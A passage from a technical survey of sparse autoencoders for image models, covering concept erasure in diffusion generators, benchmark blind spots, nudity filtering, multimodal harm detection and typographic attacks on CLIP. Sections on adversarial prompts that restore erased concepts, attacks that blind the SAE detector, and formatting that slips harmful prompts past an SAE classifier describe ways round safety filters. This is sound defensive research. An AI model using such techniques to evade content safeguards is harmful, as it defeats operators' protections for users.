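| SAeUron, published version | 78.8% | 95.5% | 95.6% | 90.0% |
| SAeUron, rerun for *SAEmnesia* | 87.2% | 85.6% | 74.1% | 82.3% |
| SAEmnesia | 94.7% | 91.4% | 88.5% | 91.5% |
| SAEParate | 95.2% | 95.9% | 94.3% | 95.1% |

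SAEParate has the highest average, though it leads SalUn by less than a percentage point, and it averaged 99.05% for styles. Labels clearly help, but they make the dictionary's features weaker evidence of how the generator represents concepts. If an ordinary SAE finds a horse feature, we learn something about how the generator represents horses. We learn much less if the training loss was designed to produce that feature.

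### Whether everything else survives

The hardest test of selectivity in UnlearnCanvas is to erase one combination, such as dogs in the Cartoon style, while keeping other cartoons and other pictures of dogs. SAEParate averaged 94.52% on this task and SAeUron 56.93%. SAeUron did worst at preserving the target's style in other pictures, succeeding only 17% of the time. For example, erasing cartoon dogs also spoiled cartoon flowers.

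SAEParate has an advantage in this comparison because its dictionary, unlike SAeUron's, was made for the targets in the test. At least a fifth of each training batch came from the 50 combinations to be erased, and the contrastive loss pulled together only images of those combinations.

In another experiment, which used fewer labels, Kim and colleagues marked images of golden retrievers as "forget" and images of 13 other dog breeds as "retain", without labeling the individual breeds. SAEParate removed golden retrievers every time but kept the other breeds only 77.2% of the time. SAeUron removed golden retrievers 75.0% of the time and kept the other breeds 33.1% of the time.

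Damage also builds up when an operator erases several concepts one after another. Kim and colleagues erased buildings, bears, birds, butterflies and cats in turn. After the fifth, SAeUron's unlearning accuracy was above 97% for every target, but its average retain accuracy had fallen to 5.0%. SAEParate's average retain accuracy was 87.7%, although butterflies still appeared in about a third of the images generated from prompts for them. In *SAEmnesia*, erasing a sequence of nine different objects left SAeUron with a retain accuracy of 48.4% and SAEmnesia with 60.9%. The two studies differ in how quickly SAeUron's retain accuracy fell, perhaps because they used different objects and multipliers, but in both it ended below 50%.

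### What suppression does to the picture

In June 2026, Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues published *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models*, a critique of the whole approach, including SAEmnesia, which some of them had helped develop. They compared activations before and after suppression at positions where the SAE had detected the target. They tested SAeUron, SAEmnesia, the SDXL Turbo dictionary of Surkov and colleagues, and G-SAE, a label-trained SAE that they adapted from research on language models.

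With each method's median multiplier, 27.6% of individual values fell outside the generator's normal range for SAeUron, 28% for SAEmnesia, 18.8% for G-SAE and 83.7% for SDXL Turbo. The lengths of the activation vectors changed even more. Normal lengths cluster around 100, but some suppressed activations reached lengths of 1,000. For SAeUron, 51.3% of the lengths were outside the normal range, and for SDXL Turbo, 100% were.

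In the horse example, changing the horse feature from 3 to −120 increases the activation's length from 100 to about 156. SAE features are never negative in training, so the decoder was never trained to reconstruct such an activation, and the later blocks of the U-Net have never received one.

Cassano and colleagues describe SAeUron's rule without the reconstruction error that Cywiński and Deja add back. If Cassano and colleagues also omitted it from their experiments, some of the shift for SAeUron and SAEmnesia would come from the SAE's imperfect reconstruction. That can't be the full explanation, because they also found large shifts for G-SAE and SDXL Turbo, where they changed the original activation directly.

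Erasure also degraded the images. Qwen2-VL, a vision-language model, flagged faults such as large grey blobs, nearly blank images and ghostly silhouettes in 57% of SAeUron's images, 49.8% of SAEmnesia's, 43.1% of G-SAE's and 61% of those from SDXL Turbo after erasure. Without erasure, the rates were 2% for Stable Diffusion and 1% for SDXL Turbo. In a sample of 150 images, a majority of 18 human annotators saw artefacts in 90.7% of SAEmnesia's images, while the model had flagged only 39.5% of them.

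Suppressing a horse feature often stops a horse from appearing, but partly by wrecking the region where it would have been. An operator wants the same scene with something else in the horse's place. Subtracting one direction doesn't produce that, because it leaves the fur feature where it was and adds nothing that belongs to an empty field.

### Using the SAE only as a detector

Cassano and colleagues kept the part of the method that worked. Their SAE finds the object and then has no further role. At each timestep, *patch embedding replacement* does the following:

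1. Mark every grid position where one of the concept's features exceeds its average.
2. Mark the neighbouring positions as well.
3. Replace the activation at each marked position with the activation from a randomly chosen unmarked position in the same grid.

A patch of horse thus becomes a copy of a patch of field or sky. The generator has just computed each copied activation, so none has an abnormal length, and there is no multiplier to tune. The arrangement may still be unusual, since a patch of sky can end up in the middle of the grass. The generator then has to make the picture coherent in the remaining steps.

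| Dictionary | Artefacts, suppression | Artefacts, replacement | Average accuracy, suppression | Average accuracy, replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | 57.0% | 16.3% | 82.29% | 84.35% |
| SAEmnesia | 49.8% | 15.5% | 91.51% | 93.45% |
| G-SAE | 43.1% | 22.5% | 89.94% | 95.33% |
| SDXL Turbo | 61.0% | 8.0% | 49.74% | 50.24% |

G-SAE has the best average, 95.33%, slightly above SalUn's. With SAeUron and SAEmnesia, replacement removed the target slightly less often than suppression but preserved the style much better. For SAeUron, the style classifier was right 86.6% of the time with replacement, compared with 74.1% with suppression.

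People's preferences were more decisive than the averages. Twenty-six participants compared images from SAEmnesia with images made by replacement with the same SAE. They preferred replacement in 885 of the 927 judgements that were not ties. In 231 of the 256 ties, they thought both images were bad. The judgements came from only 47 pairs of images, so they are less independent than their number suggests, but SAEmnesia won on just two pairs.

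The method depends on accurate detection. With SAeUron's features, artefacts fell from 98.0% to 3.9% for birds and from 74.5% to 5.9% for bears, but only from 56.9% to 52.9% for dogs, and they stayed at 31.4% for humans. Cassano and colleagues attribute such differences to how well the SAE detects each object. Marking neighbouring patches raised the rate at which SAeUron's features removed the target from 49.1% to 85.4%. Copying the nearest unmarked patch worked less well than copying a random one, perhaps because patches close to an object still carry traces of it.

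The clearest failure is on SDXL Turbo, where replacement removed the target from only 14.4% of images, about as rarely as suppression did. Few of the images had artefacts, but most of the clean ones still showed the object. There is no style accuracy for this model, so doing nothing would have scored 50%. The benchmark may be partly responsible, because its classifiers were trained on pictures that SDXL Turbo might draw differently. *SAEmnesia* reports 63.6% removal on SDXL Turbo, but with only 45.2% of other objects recognised.

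Concepts may be even harder to erase from newer architectures. In Stable Diffusion 3.5, image and text tokens pass through the same transformer blocks and update one another, so the text can bring a concept back into the image after an intervention. In an early test on a fast version of that model, SAEParate removed the target 71.7% of the time and kept other objects 60.3% of the time, compared with 43.3% and 70.8% for SAeUron.

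### Why the benchmark missed the damage

Unlearning accuracy counts an image as a success if the classifier labels it anything other than "horse". The classifier must assign one of 20 object labels, so a grey blob will usually pass. In the extreme case, SAeUron had nearly perfect unlearning accuracy after five erasures, although the generator could no longer draw much of anything.

In-domain retain accuracy is measured on prompts for other objects, where the target's features seldom fire and the SAE changes little. The style classifier is run on the damaged pictures, but it can often recognise Van Gogh from the brushwork around a hole. SAeUron's style accuracy of 74.1% in the rerun was a warning, but it was easy to overlook because it was averaged with two other numbers.

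FID, the usual measure of image quality, didn't help much either. It compares the overall statistics of two sets of images, and lower is better. In the published comparison, SAeUron scored 62.2 and SalUn 61.1, but these scores don't show that one of them might be leaving blobs. Example pictures can also mislead. Those in *SAEmnesia* use a gentler setting than the benchmark results, with a multiplier of −1 applied only in the last 25 steps. The paper says this was to reduce artefacts.

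Cassano and colleagues suggest adding the share of artefact-free images to the average as a fourth number. SAeUron then scores 72.5% with suppression and 84.2% with replacement. Kim and colleagues measured FID for SAEParate but not its artefact rate. SAEParate's multipliers for objects are mostly between −0.1 and −1, so it may damage images less, but multipliers from different dictionaries aren't directly comparable because the feature strengths have different scales.

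### Prompts designed to bring a concept back

Erasure also has to withstand users who search for prompts that make the concept reappear. Cywiński and Deja describe SAeUron as highly robust to such prompts. Later tests on the UnlearnCanvas objects support that for one kind of attack and contradict it for another. The table gives the share of images in which the classifier did not see the target, first with ordinary prompts and then under attack:

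| Method | Attack that uses the model's internals | Attack that does not |
|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | 83.7% → 34.2% | 82.0% → 79.5% |
| SAEmnesia | 97.6% → 57.5% | 97.5% → 97.0% |
| SAEParate | 94.9% → 49.7% | 93.6% → 92.8% |
| Replacement with SAeUron's features | 84.6% → 28.3% | – |
| Replacement with SAEmnesia's features | 91.1% → 56.2% | – |

Replacement made SAeUron slightly less robust, so a method that produces cleaner images isn't necessarily safer. An attack that keeps the SAE from detecting the object will defeat a detector that uses the SAE as well as a suppressor that does.

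Cywiński and Deja had already acknowledged, in an appendix to the January 2025 SAeUron preprint, that unlearning accuracy for objects falls significantly under the stronger attack. They attribute the drop to the classifier, arguing that when SAeUron removes an object and nothing takes its place, the classifier's answer is close to random, so an attack can count as successful without bringing the object back. As evidence, they report that the CLIP similarity between the images and the object's name rose only from 0.233 before the attack to 0.240 after it.

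The 34.2% result under attack probably understates SAeUron's robustness, because the classifier may be guessing at images with no recognisable object. Such guessing would also make the original scores less informative, since a high unlearning accuracy wouldn't show that the generator drew something sensible instead.

The relevant column depends on the attacker's access to the model. An attacker who can use its internals can usually also detach the SAE, and then needs no special prompt. For a generator behind a website, the weaker attack is more realistic, and it lowered none of the three methods' scores by more than 2.5 percentage points. This should somewhat reassure an operator, provided that prompts found on a public copy of the model don't also work on the hosted one.

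## Filtering unsafe content and other safety uses

Suppose an operator doesn't want an image generator to produce nude pictures. A *filter* checks each prompt or finished picture and blocks the unsafe ones. *Suppression* changes the generator's activations so that the same prompt produces a different picture, as in concept erasure. An *audit* examines what a model relies on, such as whether a nudity detector reacts to beaches, without changing the output.

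A filter only needs features that detect the concept, so it can work even if steering those features would ruin the image. It can err by missing unsafe images or by blocking safe ones (false positives). Suppression needs features that also control the output, and an audit needs features that are labeled correctly.

### What sparse features could add to a filter

Ordinary trained filters are fast but make many mistakes on difficult images. Panchal, Talsaniya and colleagues (2026), in *KidsNanny*, compared their company's filter with others on 1,054 images from the sexual category of a benchmark called UnsafeBench, of which 683 were unsafe. LlavaGuard and ShieldGemma-2 are multimodal language models fine-tuned to judge whether images are safe. The error rates below follow from the reported scores:

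| Filter | Unsafe images missed | Safe images blocked | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| KidsNanny, image only | 11% | 36% | 12 ms |
| KidsNanny, also reading text in the image | 11% | 33% | 120 ms |
| LlavaGuard | 17% | 25% | 4,138 ms |
| ShieldGemma-2 | 11% | 80% | 1,136 ms |

ShieldGemma-2's accuracy was 64.8%, the same as a filter that blocks every image. But the benchmark's safe images are unusually hard to classify. On 11,685 photographs without people, every filter had a false positive rate of about 1%.

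An SAE-based filter would encode the image, compute its feature strengths and pass them to a simple classifier. Its main advantage is that people could see which features drive a decision. *AudioSAE* (2026) describes a language-model example in which Bricken and colleagues trained a classifier on SAE features to recognise prompts about biological weapons. They found that the classifier treated a feature for academic formatting as a sign of harmlessness, so harmful prompts formatted that way could get past it.

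It isn't clear that finding such loopholes requires an SAE. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) tested classifiers on language model activations under difficult conditions, such as few examples or wrong labels. SAEs at first looked promising for finding misleading cues and poor data, but simple methods without SAEs gave similar results. Nobody seems to have compared an SAE-based image filter with NudeNet, LlavaGuard or similar filters on the same pictures. The SAE studies on images are research experiments, and none reports use in a product.

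### Suppressing nudity

Researchers have tested suppression more thoroughly. The usual test is I2P, a set of 4,703 prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images. A detector counts the exposed body parts in the resulting images. Cassano and colleagues collected results for many methods. Higher CLIP scores indicate a closer match with the prompt, and lower FIDs indicate better image quality.

| Method | Body parts detected | CLIP score | FID |
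|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, unmodified | 743 | 31.3 | 14.0 |
| UCE (edits weights directly) | 182 | 30.9 | 14.1 |
| ESD-u (fine-tuning) | 123 | 30.2 | 15.1 |
| MACE (fine-tuning) | 111 | 29.4 | 13.4 |
| SAEmnesia, one feature | 47 | 31.0 | 14.7 |
| SAEmnesia, two features | 9 | 31.0 | 14.7 |
| SAeUron | 18 | 30.9 | 14.4 |
| Patch replacement with SAEmnesia's feature | 27 | 31.0 | 14.7 |
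| Patch replacement with SAeUron's features | 21 | 30.9 | 14.4 |

By this count, the SAE methods did much better than these three weight-editing methods. Two other trained methods, CPE and AdvUn, came closer, leaving 40 and 28 detections, although AdvUn's pictures matched their prompts less well (28.1). The count also includes armpits, bellies and feet, which make up just over half of the unmodified generator's 743 detections.

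Image quality is the larger problem. With one-feature SAEmnesia, 98% of the images had artefacts, so the low body-part count partly reflects ruined images. Patch replacement with the same feature lowered the artefact rate to 39.7% and also left fewer body parts. This difference doesn't show up in the CLIP and FID scores, which are the same for replacement and suppression. Cassano and colleagues don't give artefact rates for the fine-tuned models, so it is unknown whether those models produce cleaner images from the same prompts.

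### Changing the prompt's representation

Kim and Ghadiyaram (2025), in *Concept Steerers*, leave the image network alone and intervene in the text encoder. They trained a TopK SAE with 3,072 features on the tenth of the encoder's 12 layers. To remove nudity, they encode a short list of words such as "naked" and "topless", and subtract the resulting features from the prompt's activation $x$:

$$x'=x+\lambda\,W_{\text{dec}}\,z_C,\qquad \lambda=-0.5,$$

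where $z_C$ holds the feature strengths for the word list. Nobody has to search for the right feature, and one SAE can serve every generator that uses the same text encoder.

The researchers measured how often NudeNet found nudity in images generated from the I2P prompts and four sets of adversarial prompts. Adversarial prompts often look like nonsense but make a generator produce unsafe images.

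| Method | I2P | Adversarial prompts, average | CLIP score | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 17.8% | 87.1% | 31.3 | 16.7 |
| Negative prompt | 0.74% | 27.0% | 30.1 | 18.3 |
| TraSCE (guidance during generation) | 0.45% | 5.8% | 29.9 | 17.4 |
| MACE (fine-tuning) | 1.51% | 1.7% | 28.7 | 16.8 |
| Concept Steerers | 0.36% | 4.3% | 30.8 | 18.7 |

On I2P, 0.36% is about 17 images with nudity, compared with about 35 when using a negative prompt, which tells the generator what to avoid. The advantage of Concept Steerers is therefore clearer on adversarial prompts. MACE did even better on those prompts, although Kim and Ghadiyaram describe their own method as the most robust on average. However, MACE's images match ordinary prompts less well.

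The I2P result is also somewhat optimistic, because the researchers trained the SAE on the same I2P prompts they used for testing and compared layers, dictionary sizes and values of $\lambda$ by their I2P scores. The adversarial prompts are a fairer test because they were not in the SAE's training data.

The method slowed generation only slightly, from 3.02 to 3.16 seconds per image, while TraSCE took 15.62 seconds. Twenty-two people compared 50 harmless images with versions made under nudity suppression and preferred the two about equally often (44.9% and 44.7%). For violence, an older guidance method suppressed slightly more but damaged image quality much more, with an FID of 28.75.

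It is less clear how much the SAE contributes. If the SAE reconstructs activations well, $W_{\text{dec}}z_C$ is close to the word list's activation minus a fixed offset. Subtracting that activation directly might work nearly as well, but the main comparisons don't include this control.

In *Beyond the Black Box*, Kong, Xie and colleagues (2025) report better results from features in the image network. They start from *causal minimality*, the principle that the simplest causal model consistent with the data is the true one. They prove that a sufficiently sparse model recovers a generator's true concepts individually, under several assumptions about how images arise, including that concepts vary independently enough to be told apart.

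The method trains SAEs at three timesteps, links their features into a hierarchy, and steers each feature only at its own timestep. Nudity on I2P fell to 0.25%, about five fewer images than with Concept Steerers. On Ring-A-Bell, one of the adversarial sets, it fell to 1.05%, compared with 7.02% for Concept Steerers. FID was also slightly better, at 17.0.

These results support steering at a suitable timestep, but they don't test the theorem, whose assumptions are hard to check in a real generator. The comparison with other methods also appears to contain an error. For seven of them, including MACE, the figures for two adversarial sets differ from those in *Concept Steerers*. The figures seem to be shifted by one column, so that I2P scores appear under the name of an adversarial set.

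A third option is to retrain CLIP itself. *SafeR-CLIP* (Yousaf, Fioresi et al., 2025) fine-tunes it to move the embedding of each unsafe caption or image towards that of the most similar safe one. With the retrained text encoder in Stable Diffusion, the average unsafe score over all seven I2P categories fell from 37.1 to 16.0. This score covers more than nudity, so it isn't comparable with the figures above. The change carries over to other systems that use CLIP. When LLaVA used the retrained image encoder to describe real nude photographs, the share of unsafe captions fell from 75.5% to 25.4%.

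SafeR-CLIP lowered CLIP's average zero-shot accuracy on 11 datasets from 74.3% to 60.2%, although the previous method of this kind had lowered it further, to 52.2%. Fine-tuning on safe data alone lowered it to 67.3%, so about half of SafeR-CLIP's loss may have little to do with safety. For image generation, a negative prompt reached a score of 12.3 without retraining. The case for SafeR-CLIP is therefore stronger in search and captioning, where there is no image generation process to guide.

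### Detecting harm and controlling it in multimodal models

Multimodal language models can produce harmful answers from harmless parts. The words "You smell lovely today" are a compliment, but printed over a picture of a skunk they become an insult. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Safety Evaluation Should Measure Controllability Beyond Classification*, argue that tests of such models should cover more than whether they recognise harm. They propose reporting four further properties:

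1. whether a classifier can detect the harm from the model's activations;
2. whether that signal depends on the combination of image and text;
3. whether editing the activations changes the signal;
4. whether the same edit leaves harmless inputs alone.

They tried this on LlavaGuard and Qwen3.5-9B, with an SAE of 16,384 features on layer 24 of each. To find features that respond to the combination, they compared a feature's strength on the full input with its strengths on the image and the text alone:

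$$\Delta=a(\text{both})-a(\text{image})-a(\text{text})+\bar a,$$

where $\bar a$ is its average on harmless inputs. A feature with strengths of 5, 1 and 1 and an average of 0.5 gets 3.5.

A classifier trained on Qwen3.5's activations was 88% accurate at detecting implicit toxicity in new groups of examples, but it relied mostly on the text rather than the combination of text and image. Its average estimate of the probability that an input was implicitly toxic hardly changed when the researchers removed the image (0.81 with it, 0.82 without).

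The researchers then edited the activations and measured the effect with another classifier, which takes the SAE's features as input. The table gives the drop in this classifier's estimated probability of toxicity on toxic inputs, in percentage points, and the average probability it assigned to "harmless" on harmless inputs.

| Edit | LlavaGuard: toxicity | LlavaGuard: harmless | Qwen3.5: toxicity | Qwen3.5: harmless |
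|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove a random feature | 0 | 78% | 0 | 83% |
| Remove the top-ranked feature | −87 | 0% | 0 | 83% |
| Remove the best single feature found | −87 | 100% | none found | none found |
| Remove a dense direction, without the SAE | −87 | 100% | −56 | 4% |

The dense direction is the difference between the average activations for toxic and harmless inputs. On LlavaGuard, it matched the best SAE feature, which the researchers could find only by testing candidates. On Qwen3.5, neither approach removed the signal without making harmless inputs look harmful. This is the most direct comparison in this area between sparse features and a simpler method, and it shows no advantage for the SAE.

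Removing the selected directions had a small effect on LlavaGuard's answers. On 200 image-text pairs that were safe separately but harmful together, the share of unsafe answers fell from 95.5% to 92.0% as judged by GPT-5.2, and from 91.0% to 83.5% as judged by Claude Sonnet 4.5. LlavaGuard had no failures on 200 harmless inputs, with or without the edit, and the edit added no measurable delay. Collecting the activations took about 15 hours on four GPUs, and training the SAE took another 28 minutes.

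Park and colleagues' argument is strongest against the claim that a readable feature can be used for control. It matters less for a filter, which can refuse a request without editing anything. Their tests require access to a model's activations, which users of commercial models usually lack.

Steering might also reduce *object hallucination*, in which a model mentions things that aren't in the picture. *Steering LVLMs via Sparse Autoencoder for Hallucination Mitigation* (2025) applies SAEs to this problem. *REVIS* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports about 19% less hallucination than the best earlier methods. The "sparse latent steering" in its title means intervening only at the depth where the model loses visual information. The method computes the steering direction by projection, without a learned dictionary. Any method that suppresses objects should also be tested for omissions, because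 lowering LLaVA's "knife" feature made the model leave out knives that were in the picture.

### Misleading text in images

Someone can fool CLIP by writing "tiger" on a photograph of something else. In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) defended against this by switching off features that respond to writing. They added text to images from 100 ImageNet classes and selected the features whose average strength rose by more than 1. They also selected features with similar directions, which brought the total to 495 out of 49,152, and set them all to zero in CLIP's last layer.

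They compared this with Defense-Prefix, which trains an extra token to put before each class name. The table shows accuracy on three collections of images with misleading text:

| Defence | RTA-100 | PAINT | Materzyńska and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 63% | 54% |
| Defense-Prefix | 73% | 66% | 83% |
| SAE | 72% | 67% | 79% |
| Both | 73% | 67% | 88% |

The SAE alone scored highest on only one collection, by one point. It is most useful combined with Defense-Prefix, and the two are easy to combine because Defense-Prefix changes the text side and the SAE changes the image side. The SAE lowered accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures by 0.7 percentage points. The loss would probably be larger in tasks where CLIP needs to read, such as recognising a carton by the word "MILK".

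This defence changes hundreds of features at once, and few features have much effect alone. Joseph and colleagues raised 12,000 features one at a time to a very high strength and measured how far each shifted CLIP's choice among 5,000 words. Only 1,322 passed their threshold for steerability. Even so, features could steer CLIP toward about 550 of the words, compared with about 50 for single units.

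### Audits for misleading cues

The same researchers tried to stop CLIP from relying on cues that merely tend to accompany the right answer. These cues included hair colour for gender in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, and water for waterbirds in Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto backgrounds. The researchers found features that were stronger when the cue was present and switched them off. The important measure is accuracy on the group CLIP classifies least accurately, such as waterbirds on land.

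Worst-group accuracy rose from 77.8% to 81.1% on CelebA and from 22.4% to 24.6% on Waterbirds. The CelebA percentages fit a group of 180 people, which would mean that six more people were classified correctly. When the researchers accepted a loss of up to four percentage points in other groups, worst-group accuracy reached 86.7% on CelebA and 36.6% on Waterbirds. Switching off single units instead gave almost no improvement.

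These experiments correct known problems, because the researchers used labels for hair colour and background to find the features. An audit has to find cues that nobody has labelled. The graffiti on freight cars and the bikinis in CIFAR100 are better examples of how sparse decompositions can help with that, although in both cases a person still had to notice that the cue was a problem.

Other methods find such cues without an SAE. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) removes image tokens one at a time and checks whether the most important ones lie outside the object. It found that networks with the same architecture can differ substantially in how much they rely on misleading cues, depending on their training. This method locates a cue in an image, but looking at other images that activate an SAE feature can help identify what the cue is. "Elsewhere"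 features could complicate the test, since a token on the grass may matter because it carries information about a rabbit elsewhere in the image.

*SpurLens* (2025) looks for misleading cues that multimodal language models rely on. In one experiment, simple classifiers trained on the averaged output of Qwen2-VL's image encoder missed objects far more often when the usual cue was absent. The problem can therefore begin in the image encoder, before the language model runs.

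### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

A model may also fail because an input is unlike its training data. *Out-of-distribution detection* aims to flag such inputs. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) distinguishes a change in the categories, such as a new species, from a change in the inputs, such as sketches in place of photographs. It uses a TopK SAE, whose active features could also show which concepts the network detects in the input. *Sparsity as a Key* (2026) also searches sparse representations for signs of unfamiliar inputs.

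Olson and colleagues also say that SAE features can be used for such detection, but their main experiments measure how well the features cope with unfamiliar images. They trained simple classifiers on ImageNet photographs, using either an encoder's original output or its SAE features, and tested them on other kinds of image:

| Test images | DINOv2 | DINOv2 with SAE | CLIP | CLIP with SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
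| ImageNet photographs | 83.2% | 83.8% | 79.7% | 81.9% |
| New photographs | 75.0% | 75.5% | 70.2% | 72.5% |
| Sketches | 62.2% | 63.4% | 53.5% | 53.8% |
| Deliberately difficult photographs | 58.2% | 61.8% | 42.1% | 39.6% |
| Paintings, cartoons and sculptures | 75.2% | 66.3% | 57.5% | 55.8% |

SAE features helped slightly in most cases, but they lowered accuracy on artworks by almost nine points with DINOv2 and on all five sets with ResNet. The SAEs were trained only on ImageNet photographs, so their dictionaries may lack features that matter in art.

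A detector could use a drop like this if poor reconstruction reliably marked an image as unfamiliar. But it would need a threshold, and classification accuracy doesn't show how many ordinary photographs a given threshold would wrongly flag.

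## Where methods built for text fail on images

Most of the SAE recipe for images comes from work on language models. That work relies on assumptions that hold at least roughly for text: a token is a unit of meaning, the model's output vocabulary can help name a feature, next-word loss shows what a reconstruction leaves out, one sparsity setting suits all tokens, and people can read a feature's top examples. All of these cause some trouble on images. But SAEs also have weaknesses that researchers first found in language models and that have little to do with images.

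### Tokens, names and top examples

In a language model, a token is a word or part of one, so if a feature fires on "parrot", the word itself is a first guess at the feature's meaning. An image patch token has no such label. Its borders also come from a fixed grid, so a rabbit's ear may fall inside one patch or across four. For this reason, the corner feature identified by Kim and colleagues missed corners that were split between patches.

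In later layers, a patch token also carries information about the rest of the image. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) shows this with a vision transformer trained to count objects. The network correctly predicted 2 for an image with objects A and B, and 1 for an image with A alone. When the experimenters copied only A's middle-layer activation from the two-object run into the one-object run, the prediction changed from 1 to 2. The token for A therefore also held information about B.

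Text tokens also take in context, but usually only from earlier words. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, give the example "The bar closes at 4", where the activation for "bar" can't yet reflect which kind of bar it is because that information comes later. In a vision transformer, every patch can draw on every other. The "Elsewhere" features and the causes that Han and colleagues traced both showed this.

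A language model's output vocabulary offers a second way to name a feature. The model gives each possible next word $w$ a score by comparing its last activation with a vector $u_w$. Adding feature $i$ at strength $z_i$ changes that score directly by

$$z_i\,(d_i\cdot u_w),$$

leaving aside normalisation and any effect through later layers. If the words with the largest increases are "snow", "ice" and "frost", the feature probably has to do with winter weather. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) uses this calculation, but also describes its limits. A feature may only change which tokens attend to one another, without promoting any recognisable word.

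The same calculation works for an image classifier, using its class names, as in the police van example. CLIP's text vectors provide a larger vocabulary, but the modality gap can lead to wrong names. DINOv2 has no output words.

The remaining evidence is the top examples, the inputs that activate a feature most strongly. For text, these are short excerpts with the active words highlighted, and another language model can read them and suggest what they share. A set of top images may share an object, a background, a colour and a camera angle, which makes it hard to tell which of these the feature represents. Kim and colleagues found features much easier to interpret when they showed the most active patch and class along with the top image. They still consider automatic interpretation considerably harder for images than for language.

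Top examples can mislead on text as well. Jørgensen and Hansen cite earlier work in which a unit in a language model seemed to have different meanings depending on which collection of texts the examples came from.

### How many features are active

*Prisma* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) provides software for studying vision transformers, along with more than 80 SAEs for CLIP and DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2. The SAEs cover every layer, and each decomposes activations with 768 coordinates into 49,152 features.

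For comparison, they cite SAEs for the language model GPT-2 Small, whose activations also have 768 coordinates. These use between 12 and 74 features per token. CLIP's SAEs typically used more than 500 per patch. The number also differed greatly between patch tokens and the CLS token. The table shows SAEs trained on all of CLIP's tokens with the same L1 penalty, each of which explained about 98% of the variance:

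| Layer | Active features, average over all tokens | Active features, CLS token |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,111 | 40 |
| 3 | 2,054 | 78 |
| 6 | 1,718 | 321 |
| 9 | 1,534 | 1,053 |
| 11 | 1,405 | 1,189 |

The CLS token starts as the same vector for every image and collects information through attention, so it holds little information about the image in early layers. When Joseph and colleagues trained L1 SAEs on CLS tokens alone, fewer than 5% of the features ever fired in the first four layers, while nearly all did in the last. A fixed $K$ that suits patches would therefore be far too high for an early CLS token. Language models have a milder version of this problem, which BatchTopK addresses.

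Joseph and colleagues suggest four reasons for the high counts of active features. First, images may contain denser information than text. Second, CLIP divides an image into only 50 tokens, while GPT-2 can process 1,024 at a time. If the content of those 50 tokens were spread over 1,024, 500 active features per token would become about 25. This calculation is only suggestive, because nothing shows that one image holds as much information as 1,024 tokens of text. Third, the CLS token has to summarise a whole image. Fourth, training methods developed for text may not suit images.

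The SAEs' settings probably explain much of the difference, since the weak L1 penalty allowed many features to be active at once. A simple dictionary with two features for each unit, one for positive values and one for negative values, would reveal nothing about the network, but it would rebuild any CLIP activation perfectly with at most 768 active features. An SAE that uses 2,054 is less sparse than this dictionary.

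Other SAEs use far fewer features. On the CLS token in CLIP's last layer, an L1 SAE with 386 active features explained 65% of the variance, while a TopK SAE with 64 explained 84%. Fel and colleagues' DINOv2 dictionary explained over 88% with about eight per token. But good reconstruction with few features doesn't settle how many an image needs. Joseph and colleagues still found polysemantic features with $K$ at 64 and 128, and suggest higher values may be necessary.

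### When a reconstruction lowers the loss

To test whether an SAE discards anything important, researchers replace the original activation with the SAE's reconstruction and measure how much the network's loss rises. In a language model, this is the next-word prediction loss that the model was trained to minimise, so reconstruction errors almost always increase it.

Joseph and colleagues measured the loss on ImageNet classification. For DINO, it fell in five of twelve layers, with the largest drop from 1.885 to 1.869, and rose in other layers, at worst to 2.006. For CLIP, a TopK SAE on the CLS token lowered the loss in the last five layers, by at most 0.0044, from 6.7622 to 6.7578. An L1 SAE on the same token in the last layer raised it to 6.7853.

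The CLIP figures need some care. A model that gave all 1,000 classes the same probability would have a loss of ln 1000, or 6.908. CLIP's loss is close to that, although CLIP recognises most ImageNet pictures correctly. This would happen if the calculation used CLIP's raw cosine similarities, which differ little between classes. CLIP normally multiplies them by a large constant first. If $s_y$ is the similarity to the right class and $\bar s$ the average similarity to all classes, the loss without that constant is approximately

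$$\ln 1000-(s_y-\bar s).$$

The right class's lead over the average class then rose from 0.146 to 0.150. A larger lead doesn't mean better accuracy, which depends on whether the right class outscores the highest-scoring wrong class. An SAE could increase the lead for a photograph of a hare and still make CLIP mistake it for a rabbit.

Joseph and colleagues suggest that the SAE removes noise. An SAE keeps strong patterns that recur across many images and drops small, irregular parts of the activation. If those parts interfere with classification, removing them lowers the loss.

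Another explanation is that CLIP and DINO were not trained to minimise the ImageNet loss. A change in their activations can therefore lower it by chance, or because the SAEs were trained on ImageNet images and describe the differences between those images especially well.

For CLIP, a change in scale alone could lower the loss. CLIP rescales its output vector to length 1 before comparing it with the class names. Suppose the reconstruction leaves out a part that is perpendicular to all the class names and contains 6% of the vector's squared length. Rescaling would multiply every similarity by $1/\sqrt{0.94}$, an increase of about 3%. This would account for the whole drop in the loss without changing which class comes first. Joseph and colleagues leave the mechanism open. Whatever it is, a small change in this loss is weak evidence that an SAE has preserved what matters.

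### Transcoders and circuits

An SAE describes what a layer contains but not how the network computed it. A *transcoder* imitates one step of the computation, the small network that follows attention in each transformer layer, called the MLP. It takes the MLP's input $x$ and predicts its output from a few features:

$$z=\mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \mathrm{MLP}(x)\approx W_{\text{dec}}z+b_{\text{dec}}.$$

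Researchers can then trace how features in one layer contribute to those in later layers and to the final output.

Several groups have built transcoders for image models. *Prisma* reports results for 11 of CLIP's 12 layers, with 256 to 1,024 features allowed per token. Depending on the layer, the transcoders preserved 84% to 98% of the MLP's contribution to the loss, and none lowered the loss.

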